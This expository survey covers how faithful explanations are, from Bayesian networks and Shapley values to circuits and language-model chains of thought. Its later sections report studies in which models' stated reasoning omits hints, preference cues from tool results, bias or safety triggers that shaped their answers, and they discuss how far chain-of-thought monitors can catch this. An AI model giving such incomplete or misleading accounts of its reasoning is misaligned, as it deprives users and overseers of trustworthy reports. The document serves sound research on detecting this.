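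People who saw the actual trees with the full description had three of the four highest scores for understanding, and only they could explain afterwards that the program combined features to choose songs. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all seen the one-feature version, and one person in that group could not understand why the program kept using loudness. But people who saw the actual trees with the least complete description had some of the worst scores. With four or five people in each group, any of these differences could be due to chance.

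Kulesza and colleagues advise designers who have to simplify to give up some soundness and keep completeness. This would be bad advice in the smoke case, where the unsound part of the explanation reverses the direction of the change. Users may not notice the problem. People in the study rated their explanations nearly the same for soundness and completeness, and those given the one-feature version rated it slightly more sound than complete, although it was more complete than sound.

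*How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024) keeps the distinction, treating soundness and completeness as separate parts of fidelity, along with how well an explanation conveys causes. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), a study of 327 people, low-fidelity explanations of a moderately accurate system reduced trust, but high-fidelity ones did not.

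Incomplete explanations may also feel complete. *How people detect incomplete explanations* proposes that people consider an explanation complete when they can build a single mental model from it. If so, they may overlook a missing cause when the one given already seems enough.

As the landing light example showed, an incomplete explanation can be sound and still mislead. A designer therefore has to check what a reader would conclude from it, as well as whether each statement in it is true.

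### Whether a short explanation must be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of a model too complicated to understand must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that always agreed with the model would make the model unnecessary. If it agrees 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user who can't tell which ones has no reason to trust it in any particular case.

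Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's answers and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a program uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A rule based on race could match its predictions fairly well, because race correlates with both. But telling a defendant that the program predicted an arrest because of their race would be false. Rudin would call such rules "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and for important decisions would use models that people can understand directly.

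Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will differ from the model's reasoning for some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and see little point in proving that one method after another falls short of it. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or range of inputs, and to say when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

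They also warn against assuming that a model is understandable because its designer says so. A transparent model, such as a Bayesian network, still needs short explanations, although it makes them much easier to check.

Rudin's argument is also weaker against an explanation of a single conclusion. "The earthquake lowers the probability of a burglary from 53 to 12 percent" agrees exactly with the alarm network, and it is much shorter than the network because it covers only one set of findings. A short explanation of a complicated model can be sound even though it must be incomplete. A program that can compute the correct posterior can also check each explanation before printing it, so the user doesn't have to wonder whether this is one of the bad 10 percent. However, Rudin's point about wrong reasons still stands, because comparing answers for the present findings doesn't address it.

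### Comparing the reader's belief with the model's

The most direct test is to work out what probability *q* a reader would give the target after reading the explanation, compute the model's posterior *p*, and measure how far apart they are. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which INSITE also used to score findings. For a yes-or-no target it is

$$D=p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

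Surprise is measured in bits. An event causes 1 bit of surprise if someone gave it a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if they gave it 1/4, and log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits if they gave it *q*. The divergence is the average extra surprise for a reader who uses *q* when the right probability is *p*. It is zero if the two are equal.

Suppose the program's explanation is that the first cause (the earthquake or the flammable material) accounts for what happened. A reader who believes this will see no remaining evidence for the second cause and return its probability to the prior of 0.10. In the smoke example, the correct probability is 0.50, and a reader who believed that would get 1 bit of surprise either way. A reader who believes 0.10 will get 3.32 bits if there is an ignition source and 0.15 if there is not, an average of 1.74. The divergence is the difference between the two averages, 0.74 bits.

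The table compares this reader with someone who has reasoned correctly from the alarm or the smoke but has not yet heard about the first cause.

| | Alarm | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Model's posterior for the second cause | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Belief before the explanation | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Divergence before the explanation | 0.55 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Belief after the explanation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Divergence after the explanation | 0.002 bits | 0.74 bits |

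The explanation of the alarm removes almost all of the reader's error, but the explanation of the smoke gives a large error to a reader who was nearly right.

These figures depend on what we assume the reader concludes. The divergence from the model is 0.27 bits for a reader who puts the probability of a burglary at 1 percent, but infinite for one who rules a burglary out, because the model still gives it some probability. A designer therefore needs evidence about what readers conclude. Jacovi and Goldberg think people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, since they would be judging whether it sounds plausible. But they also describe forward simulation, in which people see only the input and the explanation and predict what the model will decide. Asking people for a probability instead of a decision would supply *q*.

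An explanation can also pass the comparison while giving a false reason. If the program's explanation were that the alarm goes off at random, a reader would again put the probability of a burglary at 10 percent, and the divergence would again be 0.002 bits.

### Whether an omitted variable could change the answer

A program can test whether an omitted variable could change the model's answer, as it can when choosing which causes to name. *Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2014) measures how often a variable that nobody has observed or asked about would change the answer. It defines the variable's relevance as the proportion of combinations of the other unobserved variables' values for which changing its value changes the most probable answer.

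In Kwisthout's example, Mr. Jones is late for work. His train may be late, or bank robbers may have mistaken him for a police constable and shot him. The colour of his coat is almost irrelevant, because it could matter only if he was walking past the robbery. If news of such a shooting arrives, the colour may become relevant.

The definition was meant to save computing time, because summing over every omitted variable, as MAP does, is often impractical. To find what Kwisthout calls the most frugal explanation, a program sums only over the variables treated as relevant. It finds the best explanation for each combination of values of the remaining variables, then picks the explanation that is best for the most combinations. A sample of combinations is often enough.

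In one case from ALARM, a network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, two abnormal readings make a loss of blood volume the most probable diagnosis. There are thirteen other unobserved variables. When the program summed over five of them, this diagnosis was the most probable for 31 percent of the combinations of values of the other eight, a larger share than for any other diagnosis. When it summed over three more, the diagnosis was the most probable for every combination of the remaining five, so their values made no difference to the diagnosis. In tests on 91 random networks, summing over only the five most relevant variables gave explanations that were on average 82 percent as probable as the best ones, compared with 66 percent when summing over none.

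The most frugal explanation is not always the most probable. Suppose an unobserved variable has three equally likely values. One hypothesis has a probability of 0.4, 0.4 or 0.1 depending on that value, another has 0.3, 0.3 or 0.6, and a third always has 0.3. The first hypothesis is the most frugal because it is the most probable for two of the three values, but its average probability is 0.3, while the second hypothesis averages 0.4.

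Relevance can formally justify leaving a variable out of an explanation, though Kwisthout was not trying to shorten what users read. In the example of the alarm with six possible causes, once the alarm and the earthquake are certain, "no burglary" is the more probable answer regardless of whether the other four causes are present. All four therefore have a relevance of zero, and the program may omit them.

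That permission applies only to those findings. If there was no earthquake, each of the four variables has a relevance of 1/8, because it can change the answer only when the other three are absent. Relevance counts combinations without considering how probable they are, and in that case there is a 33 percent chance that the other three are all absent. A program that left out every variable with a relevance below 0.2 would therefore omit one that has a one-in-three chance of being able to reverse the answer.

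Kwisthout also points out that relevance ignores changes in probability that don't change which answer is most probable. Suppose the two causes of the smoke produce it together with probability 0.89 instead of 0.9. For someone who has seen only the smoke, the probability of an ignition source would become either 36 percent or just under 50 percent, depending on whether they learn that flammable material is present or absent. "No ignition source" is more probable in both cases, so the material has zero relevance even though the two probabilities differ by 14 points.

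Checking relevance also cannot reveal a missing interaction. Once someone has entered both the smoke and the material, the only variable left in the network is the ignition source itself, so there is no omitted variable to test and the false explanation passes.

### Whether the user would act differently

Many errors in a reader's belief don't change what the reader does. Suppose the second cause is present with probability *p*, checking for it costs *c*, and checking prevents a loss *L* if it is present. Checking is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *c*, or when *p* is above *c*/*L*. If a check costs 30 and the loss would be 100, the threshold is 0.3. A shortened explanation is faithful enough for this decision if it leaves the reader's probability on the same side of the threshold as the model's.

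For the alarm, both probabilities, 0.10 and 0.12, are below 0.3, so the reader is right not to check. For the smoke, the reader's probability is 0.10 but the model's is 0.50, so the reader doesn't check when they should. They save 30 but face an expected loss of 50.

A different threshold can give a different verdict. If it were 0.6, even the smoke reader would be right to do nothing, despite being 0.74 bits from the model. If it were 0.11, the alarm reader would wrongly fail to check, despite being only 0.002 bits away. But that mistake would add only 0.8 to the expected loss, which is 11.8 without a check and 11 with one. Such a mistake never adds more than *L* times the gap between the reader's probability and the model's. So a designer who does not know the user's threshold can still limit the harm if they know roughly how much is at stake.

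The same reasoning can show whether to mention causes that nobody has observed. In the alarm with six causes, a burglary has a probability of 25 percent if there was no earthquake, which is below the threshold of 30 percent. There is a 15 percent chance that the other four causes are all absent, and finding this out would make a burglary certain and change the decision. The chance that the decision would stay the same, called the same-decision probability, is therefore 85 percent. Unlike relevance, it gives more weight to combinations that are more likely to occur. A householder who could easily rule out the other causes would probably want to know about the 15 percent chance.

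### Whether the explanation predicts the model

A designer can test whether an explanation gives the right reasons by changing a finding and comparing the model's new posterior with what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. If there was no earthquake after all, the probability of a burglary rises from 12 to 100 percent. Someone who was told that the earthquake accounted for the alarm will expect a rise, but someone who was told that the alarm goes off at random will expect no change. The test therefore detects the false reason, which the comparison of beliefs missed.

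It also reveals a flaw in the explanation of the smoke, which would lead a reader to expect a change in the wrong direction if there were no flammable material.

Researchers test explanations of neural networks in a similar way, by deleting the parts of an input that the explanation ranks as most important and checking whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat-map explanations, which score each part of the input separately, assume that the parts contribute independently. That assumption is false for both the alarm and the landing light, so a designer who changes only one finding at a time can miss the effect of changing two together.

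Testing every combination of findings soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 combinations. A designer can instead test the changes a user is most likely to meet. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion that an explanation may be faithful within a limited range of inputs. The user then has to know the range. In the alarm example, adding "as long as the earthquake is confirmed" to the explanation would be enough.

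### The shortest explanation within a chosen error

Once a designer has chosen a way to measure error and a limit *ε*, the trade-off between length and faithfulness becomes a simple rule:

$$\text{choose the shortest explanation }x\text{ such that error}(x)\le\varepsilon$$

The table applies it to the smoke. The second row assumes that the reader has already worked out 42 percent from the smoke and raises this to at most 60 percent. The last column gives the thresholds at which the reader might make the wrong decision.

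| Explanation | Reader's belief | Divergence | Thresholds at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flammable material accounts for the smoke. | 10% | 0.74 bits | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| The flammable material makes an ignition source more likely. | 42% to 60% | at most 0.03 bits | 0.42 to 0.60 |
| The flammable material raises the probability of an ignition source from 42 to 50 percent. | 50% | 0 | none |

The middle sentence is the shortest that is good enough for someone with a threshold of 0.3, but someone with a threshold of 0.45 needs the numbers. Anyone who has not worked out what the smoke implies also needs them, since "more likely" might only raise their estimate from 10 percent to 15. The experiments on explaining away suggest that many people would not have worked this out.

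The limit therefore depends on the listener as well as the network. Chen, Li and colleagues include this dependence in their model of explanation as cooperative communication. Their ideal explainer reasons about what the listener currently believes, then changes those beliefs in whatever way will be most useful to the listener later. A program with no information about its users can't do this, so it would have to offer more detail on request or choose a limit that suits its most demanding users.

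The user's purpose can also change what the explanation should agree with. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of explanations that advise people how to reverse a decision, such as telling a rejected loan applicant to pay off some debt. This may be good advice even if the applicant was rejected mainly for something they could not change. But it does not explain the decision, and Sullivan thinks users should know that. Whether the advice works also depends on how debt and income affect each other in the world, which the model may have ignored. Similarly, a householder who wants fewer false alarms needs an explanation of the real alarm, not of the network.

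### Idealisation and deception

Sullivan answers Rudin by arguing that a departure from the truth is not in itself a fault, since scientists often use statements they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, is an idealisation, a deliberate distortion that helps people understand something. It assumes that gas particles do not interact. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions hardly affect the result, so the law is useful partly because it shows that these interactions can be ignored.

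Sullivan contrasts it with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To simplify the calculation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. This removed part of the effect of roads, a competing cause, so the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The institute had to revise it.

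Sullivan applies an account of idealisation on which a distortion is acceptable only if it affects things that make no difference to the result. One way to check this is an elimination test, which involves removing everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the model's decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that did this for the usual explanations of machine-learning models, but the test is easy to run on a small Bayesian network. In the six-cause alarm example, removing the four causes the explanation doesn't mention raises the probability of a burglary from 11 to 12 percent, a difference that would matter to very few people.

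"The earthquake accounts for the alarm" is also an acceptable idealisation. It leaves out the 2 percent chance that the earthquake was not enough by itself, but this changes the result by only two percentage points. The matching sentence about the smoke leaves out the interaction between the two causes, which is the main reason the model reaches 50 percent.

Like the gas law, the explanation of the alarm works only under certain conditions. If earthquakes set off the alarm less reliably, with a strength of *v* instead of 0.8, the probability of a burglary after both findings is

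$$\frac{0.08+0.02v}{0.08+0.92v}$$

At a strength of 0.3, the probability of a burglary is 24 percent, and at strengths below about 0.22 it exceeds the 30 percent threshold. A reader who had gone back to 10 percent would then make the wrong decision. A householder can't tell when an explanation of the alarm fails, as physicists generally can with the gas law. Sullivan holds that even a mathematically sound idealisation can fail if it misleads the people who receive it. A program could reduce this risk by explaining that an earthquake like this one usually sets off the alarm by itself, so the alarm is no longer much evidence of a burglary.

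This only partly answers Rudin. It defends distortions shown to be harmless, and Sullivan concludes that the leading methods for explaining machine-learning models probably distort more than that. Rudin and Sullivan could therefore agree that many current explanations are unreliable but disagree about whether better ones are possible.

Uncertainty about hidden causes can also justify a simple explanation. Gong, Valentin and colleagues (2024), in *Paradoxical parsimony*, showed 90 people which combinations of two ingredients had turned a potion into medicine. When the equipment might also have added hidden ingredients, people were less likely to conclude that both visible ingredients mattered. A Bayesian simulation shifted in the same direction, because a hidden ingredient could account for results that would otherwise need a complicated rule. But this reasoning applies to people still working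 out how something behaves. A program explaining its own conclusion already has the full network, so hidden causes don't justify omitting an interaction in its tables.

Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, divides misleading explanations into those that deceive intentionally and those that deceive unintentionally, which can result from the limits of a method or the biases of its users. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue, with support from a user study, that even explanations that follow recommended practice can deceive, because people trust them too readily. A program that uses the same sentence pattern for the alarm and the smoke would deceive its users unintentionally, but if its designer had run these tests and kept the false sentence because users liked it, the deception would be intentional.

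## Omitted causes in explanations of neural networks and language models

Anyone who has the smoke network can catch a false explanation by changing a finding and computing the new posterior. Explanations of neural networks are harder to check. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read its numbers, but none is labeled "flammable material", and no table lists what happens when two causes occur together. Researchers have to infer such facts from the network's behavior, and their usual methods miss interactions in much the same ways as INSITE and BANTER do.

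### Scores that split the credit

Many explanations of neural networks give each input a score for its contribution to the output. A common choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. A program adds the inputs one at a time, records how much the output changes as each arrives, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the changes. If *v*(*S*) is the output when the program has only the inputs in the set *S*, the score of input *i* among *n* inputs is

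$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

In the landing light example, neither switch position matters without the other. Whichever switch is added first adds nothing and the second adds 40 points, so each has a Shapley value of 20. The table compares this light with another in which each switch adds 20 points by itself.

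| | Neither switch known | Upstairs only | Downstairs only | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing light | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 20 and 20 |
| Switches that work separately | 50% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 20 and 20 |

A reader who sees "20 points each" will probably expect one switch alone to raise the chance to 70 percent. That is true of the second light but not the first, and the reader can't tell from the scores which light they describe.

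Shapley values are attractive because they don't depend on the order in which findings arrive and, unlike the contributions that Nyberg and colleagues calculate, always add up to the total change. For the burglary, the values are about +22 points for the alarm and −21 for the earthquake, which before rounding add up to the rise of just under 2. But a householder would never see the alarm add 22 points. That is the average of the 43 points it adds if the householder learns of it before the earthquake and the 2 it adds if the householder learns of it after.

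An interaction score measures what two inputs do together beyond what they do separately:

$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

This measure is 40 points for the landing light and zero for the light whose switches work separately. It is −41 for the alarm and the earthquake and +8 for the smoke and the flammable material, so its sign also distinguishes explaining away from its opposite. A program could describe the landing light correctly by reporting "nothing from either switch alone, 40 points from the pair".

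The explanation soon gets longer, though. A prompt of 100 words has 100 single scores, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Stopping at pairs can also miss an effect. If a light's state depended on three switches, and knowing the positions of any two didn't help predict it, the formula would give zero for every pair.

A Bayesian network can compute a posterior with any finding missing, but most neural networks need a value for every input, so the program has to substitute something for the inputs it leaves out. Suppose a neural network has learned the landing light perfectly, and gives 90 percent when the switches are in opposite positions and 10 percent otherwise. The upstairs switch is up and the downstairs switch is down. If the program substitutes "down" for a missing switch, the upstairs switch gets a score of 80 points and the downstairs switch gets zero. If it substitutes "up",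 the downstairs switch gets all 80. The interaction score is zero both times. Two designers who chose different substitutes could therefore produce opposite one-cause explanations of the same network, even with correct arithmetic.

Few users see these scores in raw form. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) points out that language models can now turn them into everyday language. A fluent sentence such as "both switches contributed equally" would make the scores easier to read, but readers would also be more likely to make the mistake.

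### Circuits with backup parts

Researchers also look inside a network for a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, judge circuits by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it gives nearly the same output by itself as the whole network. It is complete if it includes every important path, which they check by removing the circuit and seeing whether the rest of the network fails at the task. It is sparse if it has few connections. Researchers also call a circuit minimal if every part of it is necessary.

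One of their tasks uses GPT-2 small, an early language model, which has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A corrupted version of the sentence replaces the second "John" with "Alice", so "Mary" is no longer the obvious answer. To test whether a part of the network matters, a researcher can run the original sentence but give that part the activity it had on the corrupted one, which removes the part's contribution. The researcher can also run the corrupted sentence and restore the original activity in one part.

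The two tests find different things. In the table, two parts feed into a third, which affects the output.

| How the two parts combine | Removing one part | Restoring one part |
|---|---|---|
| OR (either is enough) | no change | output returns |
| AND (both are necessary) | output disappears | no change |
| ADDER (each adds a share) | output falls | output partly returns |

Removing one part of a network at a time misses redundant parts, because when one is removed, another still performs the same function. If corrupted parts are instead restored one at a time, the test misses parts that the network needs jointly, because the others are still corrupted. INSITE, which removes findings, and BANTER, which enters them one at a time, have the same two weaknesses.

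Most methods for finding circuits work by removing parts of the network. Some remove parts one after another, keeping earlier removals in place, which helps a little with redundancy. When two parts are redundant, removing the first doesn't change the output, so the method leaves it out. Removing the second would then change the output, so the method keeps it. The finished circuit therefore includes only the part that was tested second.

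A circuit is faithful if it can produce the output alone. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest faithful circuit includes every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate. Researchers who look for an explanation that is both faithful and short will therefore name just one of several sufficient causes. This may be enough to show how a network can produce an answer, but someone who disables the named part to stop a behaviour may find that a backup still produces the behaviour.

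Their remedy is to run both tests and classify a connection as AND if only removal finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small, the OR gates they examined almost always joined parts that did the same job, and the AND gates usually joined parts that did different jobs. They tried the combined approach with three existing search methods on three language tasks. Removing the circuits it found damaged performance more than removing equally large circuits found with the removal test alone. The results also depended less on chance. With one method, using both tests reduced the average difference between two 1,000-connection circuits found from different random starts by about 90 connections.

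The classification assumes that the two tests should find the same number of connections. If one finds many more, some ADDER connections will end up in the wrong group. Chen and colleagues also concede that their circuits were not significantly more faithful than the older ones, which makes it hard to show directly that the new circuits are better. Their theory predicts this result, since a circuit can lack a backup part and still be faithful. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would therefore have no reason to look for the missing parts.

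### Reasons that language models state

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can omit a cause of the answer, though because it comes first, it looks more like a record of how the model reached the answer than an explanation composed afterward. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If a misleading hint affects the answer by the second route, the answer can change while the reasoning stays almost the same.

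To detect such omissions, researchers usually change one detail in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that detail. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

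They then applied the same idea to 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 about medicine, using another language model to edit one concept at a time. For each concept, they measured how much the edits changed the answers and how often the explanations cited it. A model's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two.

| | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
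| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The margins of error are wide and these models are now old, but the omissions are still informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and its explanations cited the question's ambiguity. When the edit removed the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered a safety measure that the explanations left out. GPT-3.5 had the best scores, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. A single score can't distinguish between these kinds of omission, though most users would care a great deal about the difference.

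Editing one concept at a time has the same weakness as removing one part of a circuit at a time. If an applicant's name and a pronoun both reveal the same gender, deleting only one would probably not change the model's answer, so gender might appear to have no effect. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest editing several at once.

Newer models that reason at length do better, but by very different amounts. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of planted hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and others, 2025) used the same kinds of hint and, as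 Young reports, found rates of only 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

Some of these differences may come from how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young classified the same 10,276 answers by three methods, the overall acknowledgment rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning passages but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. Young infers that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but the final answers may also omit it because they are brief.

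Language models that work as agents read emails, notes and search results, where an influence can be harder to notice than a hint in a test question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 open-weight models on 5,000 prompts, each with a clue to the user's preferences. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the clue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The clue is either a direct summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the preference. It appears in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a search of the user's files.

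They counted an omission when the answer matched the preference but the reasoning did not state a decision to tailor it. Merely mentioning the preference was not enough. If *f* is the share of answers that match the preference and *r* is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, the overall rate of omission is

$$f(1-r)$$

If half the answers match and 60 percent of those state the decision, for example, 20 percent of all the answers contain an omission.

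All 15 models stated the decision in their reasoning less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when they read a summary. Omission rates were 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools. Gema and colleagues used a clue only where the same model had not taken a firm position without it, but some answers may still have matched the clue by coincidence. The absolute rates also depend on which language model judges the reasoning.

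Asking models for fuller reasons did not reliably help. When they were told to attribute every relevant fact to its source and state how it had shaped the answer, the gap in omission rates between clues from tools and clues from users narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of those seven, it narrowed mostly because the models omitted clues from users more often, so a narrower gap alone does not show improvement.

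Language models' explanations can also leave out influences that no experimenter planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes how researchers can detect these omissions by looking for inconsistencies, such as a model changing its line of reasoning to support the same answer to two contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful on this test, but not entirely faithful.

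### Whether an unmentioned hint matters

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a model's reasoning unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. A language model performs a huge number of simultaneous operations, so any readable account has to omit most of them. The reasoning may be incomplete and still describe part of the computation.

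They tested this on three small models. The usual test classified at least 80 percent of the hinted cases as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings the answer changed more than 20 percent of the time, and in one setting 60 percent of the time, which suggests that the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. A further analysis found that a hint could influence the reasoning, and through it the answer, without appearing in the text. The written steps can therefore contribute to the answer even when they omit the hint that prompted them.

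They also had each model answer repeatedly, reasoning that a hint left out for brevity should eventually appear. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for almost 90 percent of the questions, while the other two did so for less than 50 percent. When the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern, extra attempts made hardly any difference.

The 90 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a user normally reads one explanation, not 16. If the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 13 percent of attempts, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

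$$1-0.87^{16}=0.89$$

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, but it can still mislead the reader. These experiments count only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a reader who doesn't learn about the hint will expect the same answer without it and will be wrong every time.

Maes and colleagues similarly allow a faithful explanation to leave out inessential information, but not to give users a wrong picture of how the system works. In one of their examples, a user is told that a program recommended *The Bourne Identity* because it resembles spy films the user likes. The film does resemble them, but the program recommended it because other people who liked those films had liked it too. A user who wanted different recommendations would therefore not know what to change.

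Reasoning that omits some causes can still help someone watching for bad behaviour, who needs only enough signs of trouble to justify a closer look. Young reports Baker and others' argument that a chain of thought can be highly informative for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the computation. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Such reasoning would be a very incomplete explanation, but it would alert a monitor to most harmful hints.

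This defence works better for what the reasoning includes than for what it leaves out. A stated intention to deceive is a good reason to investigate, but its absence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Gema and colleagues measured how much the reasoning adds by having another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, estimate how likely it was that each answer had been tailored to the user. It scored a tailored answer above an untailored one 71 to 73 percent of the time. The reasoning contributed only 1 to 2 points of this when the clue came from the user, and no detectable amount when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 2 to 3 points from the reasoning in every condition. Tailoring an answer takes little planning, so the reasoning may reveal more about behaviour that requires many steps.

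### Whether language models explain away

A language model could also write the householder's explanation, but it would need to get the direction of the change right. The benchmark in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) includes explaining away as one of its 46 causal tasks. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) compared four models with people. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, while Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not do so, perhaps because they treated the causes as tending to occur together.

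Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 models on 11 problems about two causes of one effect, which 48 students had answered in an earlier study. Explaining away is measured by how much more probable one cause is, given the effect, when the other cause is absent than when it is present. In the alarm example this would be 100 minus 12, or 88 points. The students averaged about 10 points, and most of the models scored much higher. Most models also treated the causes as independent when the effect was unknown, but the students often did not. Irrelevant text in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, and reasoning step by step largely restored it.

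A higher score is not necessarily more accurate, because the problems gave no probabilities and so had no single correct answer. The answer depends heavily on whether an unmentioned cause could have produced the effect. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that something other than the two listed causes sets off the alarm. If the alarm sounds and there was no earthquake, the probability of a burglary is then 48 percent instead of 100, and the measure falls from 88 points to 36. Dettki and colleagues fitted a small Bayesian network to each set of answers and found that the students allowed more for unmentioned causes than most of the models did. Ignoring such causes may be appropriate in a laboratory problem, but in a real house it could make a program far too confident that there was a burglar.

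The prompts also described each cause as able to produce the effect on its own, so the problems resemble the alarm example, not the smoke example. A model that always lowered the probability of one cause after confirming another would do well on these problems but fail on the smoke example, where the probability should rise.

The fitted networks predicted most models' answers well, including answers to problems left out of the fitting. At least for problems of this kind, they come close to being a known model against which to check a language model's explanations. But all the fitted networks used a noisy-OR, which always implies explaining away when the effect has occurred, so they could not represent a language model that correctly inferred that flammable material makes an ignition source more likely.

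Language models may also have trouble reporting how much a probability changes. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) found that eight reasoning models rarely gave probabilities near the middle of the scale when judging how likely an effect was. The study did not test judgments about causes. If models also avoid middle probabilities when judging causes, a model might struggle to report that the alarm alone makes a burglary 53 percent likely, and the later fall to 12 percent would then have the wrong starting point.

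### Checking an explanation without a known model

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?* that the true causes of a language model's behaviour are usually unknown. They therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. This is the same test as changing a finding in a Bayesian network, except that the investigator has to run the model many times and count the results.

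The language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The explanation that the parameter names misled the model gives only one cause, but it makes a testable prediction, which the renaming confirmed.

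Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to evaluate three tools that read a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Another AI system had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output stated the connection in only 0.6 percent of the cases where it existed.

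Karvonen and colleagues found that language models could learn to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same data predicted these effects equally well. The study therefore gave no evidence that a model has special access to its own reasons. If that is right, a model's explanation of its own behaviour needs the same checks as an explanation from any other source.

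Karvonen and colleagues' method can still miss interactions. If either of two phrases in a prompt is enough to cause an error, only deleting both will reveal the cause. But they filtered out edits that changed several things at once, because such edits make it hard to identify a single cause. An investigator who suspects an interaction needs four versions of the prompt: with both phrases, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. At 30 responses per version, testing one pair takes 120 responses.

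Precise measurements are also harder to get from a language model than from a Bayesian network, which gives even a two-point change exactly. An investigator would need about 3,800 responses to each version of the prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 percent in how often a language model makes an error. Thirty responses are plenty for detecting a change like the one in Gemma's error, and are usually enough to show the direction of a large change.

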